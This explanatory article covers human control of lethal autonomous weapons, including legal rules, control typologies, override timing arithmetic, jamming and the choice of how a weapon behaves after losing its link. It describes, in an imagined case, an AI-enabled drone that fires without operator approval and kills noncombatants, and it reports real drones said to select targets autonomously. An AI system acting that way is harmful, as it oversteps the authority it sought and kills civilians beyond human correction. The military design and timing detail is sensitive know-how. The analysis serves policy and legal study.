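# Direct and indirect human control of lethal autonomous weapons: operator override and reliability by design

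## What autonomous weapons are and how an attack with one proceeds

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by shooting at it or flying into it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Others search the ground for radars or vehicles.

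The two main forms of human control over these weapons are direct control, in which an operator can approve, steer or stop the weapon's actions while it is running, and indirect control, in which people determine its behaviour beforehand through design, testing and legal review. Governments, armed forces and lawyers disagree about how far good design can replace an operator who can stop an attack. Knowing the steps of an attack makes this disagreement easier to follow.

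### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies nearly the same test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). In the ICRC's description, a person activates the weapon, which then applies force when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user knows what kind of target the weapon will strike, but not which one, or exactly when or where.

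This definition depends on what a weapon does, so even crude technology can meet it. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, in which the sensor may be a pressure plate and the target profile a weight, though the American directive does not cover mines. An autonomous weapon also does not need machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that existing autonomous weapons mostly run on simple rules that programmers wrote by hand.

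A drone that only navigates by itself, or only locks on to a target a person has already picked, is not autonomous in this sense. Neither is software that recommends targets to a headquarters but applies no force. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. The ICRC counted only 49 of them as meeting its definition. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to a person.

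The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover command software once it can assign targets to drones and order strikes without a person. This would apply the rules to more systems while keeping the same test, which is whether a system selects and engages targets.

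States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers, and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the parties gave an expert group two more years to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

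The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) adds a verb to the test, requiring that the weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target. Because people always decide what kind of target a weapon looks for, one could argue from this wording that no weapon ever selects anything. The chair ruled out this reading at the group's September 2026 session. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still meets the test when people fix a category of targets and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack.

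### One attack, from design to assessment

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. An army might want one that destroys enemy air-defence radars.

Engineers first decide what the munition can sense and what will count as a match, in this case a pattern of radio emissions typical of certain radars. They also decide whether it will have a receiver for orders to stop, and what it will do when its time runs out or it drifts outside its area. These choices constrain everyone who uses the munition later, since an operator cannot call it off if it has no receiver.

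Testing follows. Verification and validation check that the system meets its specification and that the specification fits the real task. Test and evaluation then measures how the munition performs, ideally in conditions close to war, with an enemy who jams signals and sets out decoys. At this stage, people can send the design back or clear it only for some conditions.

In the legal review, lawyers ask whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances they expect to meet. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective fails the review. The Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before fielding, presumably because lawyers may have little beyond plans to examine at the first.

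Once the munition is in service, commanders far above the launch crew make the first decisions about its use. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research describes three levels of command in *The human element in decisions about the use of force*. Strategic commanders turn a political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the use of force.

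*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO staffs start with a pool of candidate targets and narrow it by repeatedly applying operational and legal criteria, until a commander approves some for attack. For an ordinary weapon, this process ends with a particular object, but for the radar-hunting weapon it ends with a category of target, a place and a period, such as radars of one type in one valley for the next two hours. The commander limits the weapon's use by setting these bounds.

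The crew then launches the munition, which is the last step that requires a person. Anything people do after that depends on the munition's design, a working radio link and the time left.

During the search, the munition flies its pattern and compares the signals it receives with the profile. An operator with a link can watch, shift the search area or end the mission. When a signal matches, the munition selects that emitter. A person is in the loop if the munition must wait for their approval, on the loop if it goes ahead while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can step in.

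Lawyers disagree about whether "selection" here means only the munition's act of finding this radar or also includes the commander's earlier choice to hunt radars. Sari takes the wider view and concludes that neither identifying nor selecting a target is ever fully automatic. On that view, the useful question about any weapon is which parts of the job the operator does and which the machine does.

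Once the munition dives, an operator can break off the strike only if the design allows it and the link holds. Afterwards, people assess whether the radar is out of action and whether the munition hit anything else, and decide whether to send another. They can also report what they learn to the engineers. The American directive provides for collecting data after fielding and for new tests when the software changes, so an error in one attack can lead to a correction before the next.

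### Three weapons on the same sequence

Weapons differ in which decisions they leave to the machine. The table compares a ship's close-in defence gun, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates, and the radar-hunting munition.

| Stage | Close-in gun | Missile to fixed coordinates | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's decision | When to switch on the automatic mode | Which target, where and when | Which kind of target, in what area, for how long |
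| Search | By the gun's radar | None | By the munition's sensors |
| Choice of the specific target | By the gun | By a person, before launch | By the munition |
| Place of the strike | Close to the ship | The chosen coordinates | Somewhere in the search area |
| Assessment | By the gun, then the crew | By people | By people |

The best-known close-in gun is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and has been adopted by more than twenty other states. Sari notes that it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the cycle. Although this is about as autonomous as a weapon gets, Phalanx is among the less troubling cases because it fires at missiles and aircraft, mostly where there are no civilians, with a crew on hand who can cancel the attack. The ICRC reports that militaries similarly use most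 autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time.

A missile's flight can be entirely automatic, and its crew may have no way to recall it. The ICRC still treats such a missile as different in kind from an autonomous weapon, because its user chose the target, time and place at launch, even if the missile takes a while to get there. The absence of an override therefore does not make a weapon autonomous; that depends on whether the target is still to be chosen after the user activates the weapon.

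Loitering munitions fall on both sides of that line, because the term describes how a weapon flies and not who chooses its target. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), in the law and policy journal Just Security, considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, could chase a target after losing the radio link, but an operator had already picked that target and flown the weapon most of the way.

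### The legal rules

International humanitarian law is the body of treaties and customary rules that governs conduct in war. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and its duties fall on people. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack come up repeatedly in the debate.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one an hour later, but the status of other objects can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and has returned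 to purely civilian use before the strike. A target profile that describes the bus's shape would match it both while it carried troops and afterwards.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids attacking it if the civilian harm that attackers should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. The expected harm depends on what surrounds the target, but a munition may receive the same signal from a radar on a bare hillside as from the same radar next to a full school.

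Precautions in attack are duties of care before and during an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They can fulfill this last duty only if someone can still receive new information and stop the attack.

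Autonomous weapons create a timing problem for the duty to verify. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments and that, with these weapons, they can do so only before activation. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Sari disagrees. He breaks verification into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, classifying the target legally and identifying the individual target. He argues that because the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, nobody can fully meet it until the weapon has found that person or object.

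The ICRC's reading leaves the judgement to people but requires a degree of foresight that is realistic only under tight limits. Sari's reading is closer to how the weapons work. Its drawback is that the machine does part of the checking, so how reliably it does this becomes a legal matter as well as a technical one.

### What is in use in Ukraine

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are not autonomous weapons. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. It also estimates that a single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, requires three to six people. Narrower automatic functions, mainly target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine.

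Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, shows the typical mixture of human control and automation. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by themselves.

The most likely exception is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the problem may be that CSIS uses a demanding standard, under which a drone must take a goal and work out the rest, including its own route. A munition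 that only selects its own target within an area meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, whether or not it can plan a mission.

The public evidence for the Russian V2U drone comes largely from Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the war, and outsiders have trouble verifying such claims. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link, and some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this.

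An ordinary drone needs a continuous radio link so that a person can fly it, recognise the target and fire. Jamming cuts the link by drowning the signal in noise, and hills or distance can also cut it. According to CSIS, most drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course. This gives armies a reason to use drones that can finish an attack without the link. But an operator's order to stop travels over the same link, so when it is jammed, the operator cannot call the drone back.

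## How direct and indirect control are told apart

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), Firlej and Taeihagh distinguished direct from indirect control by comparing American rules for autonomous weapons with those for self-driving cars. They thought the debate had stalled over the meaning of "autonomy", and that regulators would learn more by asking what people still do when a machine does most of the work.

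Firlej and Taeihagh list several types of direct and indirect control and state who operates the system, who can intervene, and what each type requires.

| Type | Who operates | Who can intervene | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | A person | A person | A qualified operator, actively present; a system that completes tasks in the time the operator intends |
| Direct: on the loop | The system | A person | An operator with relevant credentials; a manual override that works at any time |
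| Direct: remote control | The system or a person | A person | A link to a qualified operator; two-way communication; monitoring information |
| Indirect: design control as default | The system | The system or a person | Verification and validation; test and evaluation; compliance with the law; malfunction alerts; wireless communication and location tracking; a data recorder; operator credentials |
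| Indirect: control by "ethical code" | The system | The system | The same as for design control, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

"Design control as default" is the ordinary form of indirect control. Engineers build and test the system, lawyers check it, and users rely on it to behave as intended. In control by "ethical code", developers also decide in advance how the system should act when some harm is unavoidable.

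The types in the table overlap. Remote control describes where the operator is, and Firlej and Taeihagh accept that it can be in-the-loop or on-the-loop control, depending on the technology. A pilot who flies an armed drone by radio and fires its missile is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches a self-guiding drone over the same link and can call it off is on the loop. Control by "ethical code" is design control with one more demand on the programmers.

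### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon system senses, picks a target and fires. Override is a feature of on-the-loop control, which the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2013) defines as control in which the operator can intervene and end the engagement. When a person is in the loop, there is nothing to override because the weapon does not attack until that person acts.

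Many people use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that involves a person. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, suspects that the phrase has spread because it is reassuring. It has a definite meaning in machine learning, where a person might label the training data or approve a model's outputs. When applied to weapons, however, it could refer to an operator who approves each strike, an operator who can only abort, or an engineer who shaped the software years earlier.

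Firlej and Taeihagh also define in-the-loop control inconsistently. When they discuss weapons, an in-the-loop machine is one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. In their final typology, in-the-loop control means constant and uninterrupted physical control, like that of a driver at the wheel. A drone that finds a tank and then waits for human approval to strike fits the first definition but not the second. The first is more useful for weapons, since a guided missile would stop meeting the second as soon as it left its launcher.

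Just Security matches "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The match is imperfect because the Pentagon also counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, and a crew may have no way to stop one after launch.

A weapon that waits for a person to approve every attack is not selecting and engaging targets by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon while its crew uses it that way. For autonomous weapons, direct control over an attack therefore mostly means on-the-loop control.

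The same machine can move between the categories, because they depend on how it is set up and used, not on what it could do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. But Just Security reports that, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

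The typology has no separate row for being out of the loop. The closest match is design control in which only the system can intervene.

### Where the types come from

Remote control and the "ethical code" both come from the half of the study about cars. California required manufacturers to link driverless cars to remote operators who could take over. The ethical code comes from unavoidable crashes, where developers have to decide beforehand what the car should do. Firlej and Taeihagh leave both types out of their separate summary for weapons. A military equivalent of the ethical code might be a rule for what a munition does if a bus pulls up beside the radar it is attacking during the final dive.

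The malfunction alerts, location tracking and data recorders in the table also come from rules for cars. For weapons, design control requires verification and validation, test and evaluation, compliance with the law, and established training, doctrine and tactics.

The military half of the typology is based on two clauses in the first version of the US Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012. One clause requires a design that lets the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Firlej and Taeihagh call this "human control-by-design". The other requires the weapon to complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intend or, if it cannot, to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement". Firlej and Taeihagh call this control with a "finger on the button" and treat it as the operator's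 power to override.

They see a difference in timing between the two. People fix control by design before an engagement, whereas an operator uses the button during one. (They call the latter *ex post*, or after the fact, which is a little misleading, since an override is no use after the strike.)

Firlej and Taeihagh also think the two kinds of control raise different problems for regulators. Rules about design have to make a weapon trustworthy, by which they mean reliable and predictable. Reliability is how often a weapon performs as intended under stated conditions, and predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in the conditions it will meet. Drawing on work by Heather Roff and David Danks, they note that soldiers can form this kind of trust by watching how a weapon behaves, without understanding how it works inside. The override is "an insurance policy" for emergencies.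 It needs guidelines on when to use it, and they found none in the directive.

At one point Firlej and Taeihagh define indirect control as a level of trust in the system's performance. This seems wrong, because trust is an attitude of the user and can be misplaced. A crew whose munition has worked on ten quiet days may trust it completely, then find on the eleventh that it fails under jamming, which nobody had tested it against. It is safer to define indirect control by what people did to determine the weapon's behaviour, and to treat justified trust as their goal.

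Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the 2012 directive said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the current 2023 version says only that testing and training will "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

### Weapon A and Weapon B

Firlej and Taeihagh test their distinction on two hypothetical weapons. In both cases, people decide at the outset what kind of target to attack, and the weapon chooses the specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A once it has chosen. Weapon B's operator can veto the attack but has very little time to do so.

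Weapon A is easy to classify because it attacks with people out of the loop. A radar-hunting munition with no receiver for orders would be a Weapon A. Real examples may already exist. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' Ukrainian maker said that AI had identified the targets within a chosen area.

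People still control Weapon A indirectly, through the target profile they wrote, the tests they ran and the legal review they carried out. Someone also decided to launch it. But no one can correct a mistake during the attack.

Weapon B is harder to classify. It has an operator and an override, so according to the table it is under on-the-loop control. Firlej and Taeihagh doubt that this is enough. They ask under what conditions a person can actually use the override, and leave the question open.

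The directive's glossary partly answers this by defining a supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A half-second veto does not give a person that ability, so a Weapon B with such a veto is effectively a Weapon A. If the operator has two minutes and a clear view of the target, it is hard to deny that they have direct control. The classification changes somewhere between these cases, but the table does not show where because it records only whether an override exists, not whether anyone can use it.

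Even an operator with enough time may not know whether to step in. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine that Weapon B strays beyond its assigned targets while fighting an enemy whose own autonomous weapon will not stop until it has destroyed its opponent. Stopping Weapon B could prevent a wrongful strike but also lose the fight. They ask which legal, ethical and technical criteria the operator should use to decide. The law settles part of the decision. Attackers must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, whatever the enemy's weapons are doing. The law does not settle what the operator should do if Weapon B has moved on to a lawful target that nobody assigned to it.

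In-the-loop control can give a person as little real control as a half-second veto, because the loop terms describe who is able to act but not how much that person knows. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The weapon never fires without a human command, but the person has no idea what it is firing at. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States similarly argued in the Geneva talks that an operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends is exercising little judgement.

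### Weapons that stop, ask or lose their link

A munition might score how well each radar signal fits its target profile and break off the attack if the score falls below a threshold. This is indirect control, because engineers chose the threshold long before the flight and no person stepped in to stop the attack. The operator may not learn that the attack was broken off.

This munition is a problem for Firlej and Taeihagh because it could satisfy their "finger on the button" clause without an operator directly controlling it. The clause requires the weapon to end the engagement or request input when it cannot finish as intended. Firlej and Taeihagh read it as saying that an operator can override a weapon that exceeds its time limit, but the text does not give the operator the power to intervene unless the weapon requests input.

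The operator's power to intervene appears elsewhere in the 2012 directive, in the definition of supervised weapons and in a requirement for clear procedures to deactivate system functions. The distinction between direct and indirect control therefore still holds, but these passages support it better than the one cited.

Now suppose that the munition requests permission whenever its score is in the middle range. The operator's reply is direct control, because a person decides on a particular attack while the weapon is running. But the engineers decided which attacks would need the operator's permission. If the software gives a high score to a civilian weather radar, the munition attacks without requesting permission.

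The engineers also decide what the weapon does if the operator doesn't reply. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined example. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. The drone has received neither approval nor rejection, and it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

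This drone is a Weapon B, although it looks like an in-the-loop weapon to its operator because it requests approval before it attacks. It attacks if the operator doesn't respond, so the operator has only a short time to veto the attack. If the engineers had designed it to hold fire when it received no response, the same operator at the same screen would have been in the loop. The "finger on the button" clause is cautious in the cases it covers, since it requires the weapon to seek input before it continues.

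Direct control of a remotely controlled weapon lasts only as long as the communications link. After that, what the weapon does depends on instructions that people gave earlier. It might crash, fly home, finish an attack on a target its operator had already picked, or start looking for its own targets. If it flies home, its designers have ensured that losing the operator also ends the attack. If it finishes the attack, it still strikes the target the operator chose, but nobody can call it off. If it starts its own search, it operates as a Weapon A from then on.

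The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets after losing communications. They could engage only what an operator had already selected. The 2023 version exempts some semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but not those with a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Both rules require officials to consider what a weapon can do without its operator, even if they expect the operator to be there.

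### Why every override depends on design

The "finger on the button" clause begins with how the system "is designed", and it is one of the things senior officials had to check before a weapon entered formal development. Firlej and Taeihagh have therefore derived both direct and indirect control from design requirements. The clause on human judgement also makes the two kinds of control harder to tell apart, because one way a design can let operators exercise judgement is to give them an override.

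Firlej and Taeihagh partly concede this, accepting that prior design may determine how the button works and that direct control operates only together with design features. To stop a munition in flight, an operator needs a display that shows what it is doing, a working link, a receiver on board and software that carries out the order. The munition must also leave enough time between choosing a target and hitting it. Engineers decide most of this, though the enemy can also affect whether the link works.

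Direct control depends on indirect control, because an operator can only use an override that someone has designed. Indirect control can exist without direct control, as with Weapon A. Armed forces therefore choose between relying on design alone and relying on design together with an operator, so it is misleading to present direct and indirect control as rival options.

Testers therefore have to test the override too. An operator is also a weaker safeguard than they may seem if one software fault can both send the weapon after the wrong target and block the order to stop.

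### When people make the decision

If overrides are themselves a product of design, the obvious candidate for what distinguishes direct from indirect control is timing. Under direct control, a person can still make a decision while the weapon is running, whereas under indirect control people have made all their decisions beforehand.

Distinguishing direct from indirect control by when a person made the decision works well in the hard cases. The threshold at which a munition breaks off an attack is set in advance, so it is indirect control, while an operator's reply to a request during the operation is direct control. If the communications link is lost, only indirect control remains.

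Firlej and Taeihagh's typology has no type for limits on use that are set after the designers have finished but before the weapon starts to search, such as when a commander confines a munition to one valley for two hours. These limits resemble design in that they come before the engagement, but the commander sets them for a single mission and may know a good deal about the valley.

Wood (2026) argues that control over a weapon need not be direct or simultaneous to be meaningful, since otherwise planting anti-tank mines or firing long-range artillery would be inherently problematic. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. For Wood, control depends on the policy loop, so people outside the firing loop can still be in control if they understand the weapon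 and set tight rules for it.

Horowitz and Scharre reach a similar view from the history of weapons. Soldiers cannot recall a thrown rock or many modern missiles, yet we say that they control these weapons. This is because, they argue, trained operators understand how the weapon will function and what its limits are. Design, testing and training together form one of their three components of meaningful human control. The other two are that operators make informed, conscious decisions and that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful.

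Wood illustrates his argument with an office thermostat that he can set only in the early morning. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit and will fall ill if the room is too cold. If Wood forgets to turn up the heat, he has failed in his duty, but he has not lost control of the thermostat.

That seems right for this example, but Wood knew in the morning that the colleague was coming. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, Wood could have set the thermostat carefully and still been unable to warm the room. An autonomous weapon more often faces this kind of surprise, because it may search for hours where people move about. Wood partly allows for this when he accepts that precautions will probably need to increase with the distance and time between a weapon's release and its strike. But the only precautions a commander can take against something nobody foresaw are to shorten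 the search or shrink the area.

Timing matters mainly because it affects what people can know. A later decision can take account of a bus that has just arrived. Someone who presses a button when a light comes on adds little control because their decision, though made at the last moment, uses no more information than the engineers had. Direct control is best judged by whether someone can still change the course of an attack in light of facts about that attack.

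### Control across a weapon's life

Trabucco objects to judging human control only by the operator's part in an attack. In her example of a Reaper strike, the public asks whether the operator had meaningful control, which she thinks is the wrong question. Many people helped bring about the strike, and she looks for human control at three stages of the weapon's life.

During design and development, engineers set limits on the system's behaviour and decide how it should respond to unexpected events. During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use it in a given environment. Using it in open sea or empty desert poses far less risk to civilians than using it in a city. The operator is involved in the last stage, tactical planning and engagement. How well the operator can supervise the system depends partly on earlier choices, such as how the display presents a target.

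The commander who picks the valley and the two hours fits clearly into the life-cycle view but not into the typology. The life-cycle view also explains the Reaper strike better. The operator was slow, but a designer had let the drone fire without an answer, and a planner had authorised strikes in remote areas when a residential area was only fifteen seconds' drive away. Investigating only the operator would miss the designer's and planner's decisions.

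Its weakness is that it finds some control almost everywhere but gives no way to tell whether there is enough. Trabucco asks whether a developer's choices amount to meaningful control but does not answer, and she declines to say that the stages together amount to meaningful control. A reviewer deciding whether to field Weapon B would learn from her whom to question, but would still need to find out whether its operator can stop the weapon in time.

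## When an operator can stop a weapon in time

Weapon B's operator can override it only if five conditions hold, and a reviewer can check each one separately. According to the ICRC, the operator must know what is happening, have enough time to step in, and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. Two other conditions are easy to overlook: the weapon must still be stoppable, and the operator must have the authority to stop it.

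### How each condition can fail

The operator needs current information about the particular attack. A munition may report its position, its fuel and how well a signal matches the target profile without revealing that a bus has just parked beside the radar. The Department of Defense requires "transparent feedback on system status", which covers the weapon but not its surroundings. Sharkey proposes a stricter standard in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, under which the commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area when starting an attack and able to react to anything that has changed since the planning.

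An operator can stop a weapon with a switch within reach or an order sent over a link. The 2012 American directive exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review if operators were on site, where they could shut the weapon down by hand. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the current version also exempts these weapons when the operators are elsewhere on a network. Crews no longer have to sit beside the weapon, but an enemy can jam a network far more easily than it can disable a hand switch.

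Even an order that reaches the weapon may arrive too late to carry out. A diving munition could pull up if it has enough height, steer into empty ground if it has enough time, or disarm its warhead if the fuse accepts orders in flight. The ICRC also warns that stopping immediately can do harm, as when a self-driving car halts on a busy highway. Handing manual control to a person who has not been following events is even riskier.

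Authority matters because the person who spots a problem may not be the one allowed to act on it. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), written by a former Navy fighter pilot, describes a sensible arrangement for planned strikes on fixed targets. A senior official approves the target after consulting lawyers, but the pilot can call off the attack, for example if civilians are in the area. An operator who had to phone a superior first would spend much of the available time on the call.

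The person who could stop an attack may also lack information that a colleague has. In 1994, a controller on an American radar aircraft let two US Army helicopters into the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Another controller on the same aircraft was talking to the fighter pilots but did not know the helicopters had been let in. The pilots shot both helicopters down, killing 26 people.

### The time calculation

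Each step of an override takes time. Data travels to the operator, who has to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. The order then travels back, and the weapon carries it out. The override works only if:

**data delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + order delay + stopping < time left before the strike becomes irreversible**

The deadline is the last moment at which the weapon can still break off, which may come well before impact.

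*Technology and Society* puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second for a reflex like braking, even for someone paying perfect attention. Working out whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor takes much longer, so a faster radio often saves little time.

Suppose a munition recognises a target at 1,500 metres and closes at 50 metres a second, so it will hit in 30 seconds. The link adds a total delay of 2 seconds, and the operator needs 12 seconds to notice, review and decide. For simplicity, assume that the munition responds instantly and can break off until the moment it hits. The override then takes 14 seconds, which leaves 16 seconds to spare.

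Now suppose that one operator supervises five munitions that recognise targets at the same moment, and reviews them one after another. An order can travel during the next review, so the link adds 2 seconds only once. The second munition can receive its order after 26 seconds, but the third munition's order would arrive at 38 seconds, 8 seconds after impact, so the operator cannot review three of the five attacks in time to stop them.

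The number of engagements that one operator can check is this figure, rounded down:

**(distance ÷ speed − link delay) ÷ review time**

The table keeps the distance, link delay and review time the same and varies the speed and the number of munitions.

| Closing speed | Time to impact | Engagements checked, at most | Unchecked out of 2 | Unchecked out of 5 | Unchecked out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
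| 25 m/s | 60 s | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 m/s | 30 s | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 100 m/s | 15 s | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 150 m/s | 10 s | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

At 50 metres a second, one operator can supervise two of these munitions but not three. To check all five, the army would need three operators, or sensors that recognise targets at 3,100 metres. The limit also depends on how late a munition can be stopped. If it cannot pull out of its last 250 metres, the operator has 25 seconds and can check only one.

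One operator can keep up with any number of matches if they come at least 12 seconds apart. A trial that presents targets one at a time would therefore not show whether the operator can keep up when matches come closer together.

Armies need fewer operators if each one can control more weapons. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics says that autonomous functions let one operator control more systems at once. Ukraine values this because Russia has larger forces. But an operator who still has to check every attack can control only a limited number of weapons.

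### Seconds in missile defence, hours in a search

Missile defence leaves an operator the least time. In another invented case, radar detects missiles 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so they will arrive in 20 seconds. With the same link and review times, one operator could check only one missile. If six were coming, the crew would have to let the system deal with the other five or risk being hit. Technology and Society gives this shortage of time as the reason militaries let defences such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome authorise their own launches.

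The Department of Defense exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target only objects. A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can handle. The policy still calls for an operator who can intervene, but that operator has little chance of checking each shot during such an attack. The operator can switch off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft approach or after a first mistake, but even that can come too late. The ICRC notes that air defences have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could deactivate the defences.

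A late override is still worth having if the weapon can fire again. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, its ammunition, how fast it attacks, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. Suppose a drone with eight missiles starts firing at the wrong targets, one every 20 seconds, and its operator halts it 50 seconds after the first shot. The drone has fired three missiles by then, but the override stops it from firing the other five. If the weapon were a single-use munition, an override that late would prevent no harm because the munition would already have been used.

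Slow searches look much easier to supervise. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its user has chosen, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. During a search that long, a ceasefire might begin or refugees might enter the area, and an operator with a link to the weapon could call off the search.

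However, Scharre says it may not be possible to recall a Harpy once it is in the air. If so, its long flight gives the operator no extra control, and gives the munition more time and a larger area in which to find a wrong target. No matter how long a munition searches, its operator has only seconds to stop it once it dives.

The ICRC notes that civilian operators often supervise robots instead of steering them directly when signals take a long time to travel, as in space or deep under the sea. The operators then have to foresee when the robot will need help, which requires a predictable environment, and battlefields are rarely predictable.

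### When the link fails

Links can fail without any jamming. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Its signal can drop out during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment cited by 24 Канал. The operator may therefore lose the ability to override the drone in the last seconds of an attack, when the camera probably has its best view of the target.

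Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does next.

| Response to a lost link | Effect on the attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target the operator has picked | The strike goes ahead | Nobody can react if civilians arrive |
| Continue searching | Any match can lead to a strike | Nobody can correct a false match |
| Return | The attack ends | The weapon needs fuel, navigation and a safe way to land with its warhead |
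| Wait for the link to come back | The attack is on hold | The weapon uses fuel, the enemy may shoot it down and the target may leave |
| Disarm | The attack ends | The enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer |

The Hornet continues to the target its operator picked. Ukrainian firms sell similar equipment, including the TFL-1, a module that fits several types of drone and finishes the attack after the operator marks a target. The American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, instead lands itself at an emergency airfield. A Harpy cannot do this because its crew cannot recover it.

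If a weapon disarms when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy who can jam the link can stop it. Jamming a weapon designed to carry on only prevents the operator from overriding it. Waiting for contact to return is a compromise, but the weapon then needs another rule for when its fuel runs low.

A designer can also make a munition return if it loses the link while searching but finish the attack if an operator has already picked the target. The 2012 American rule on lost communications allowed this combination, but the 2023 directive omits the rule.

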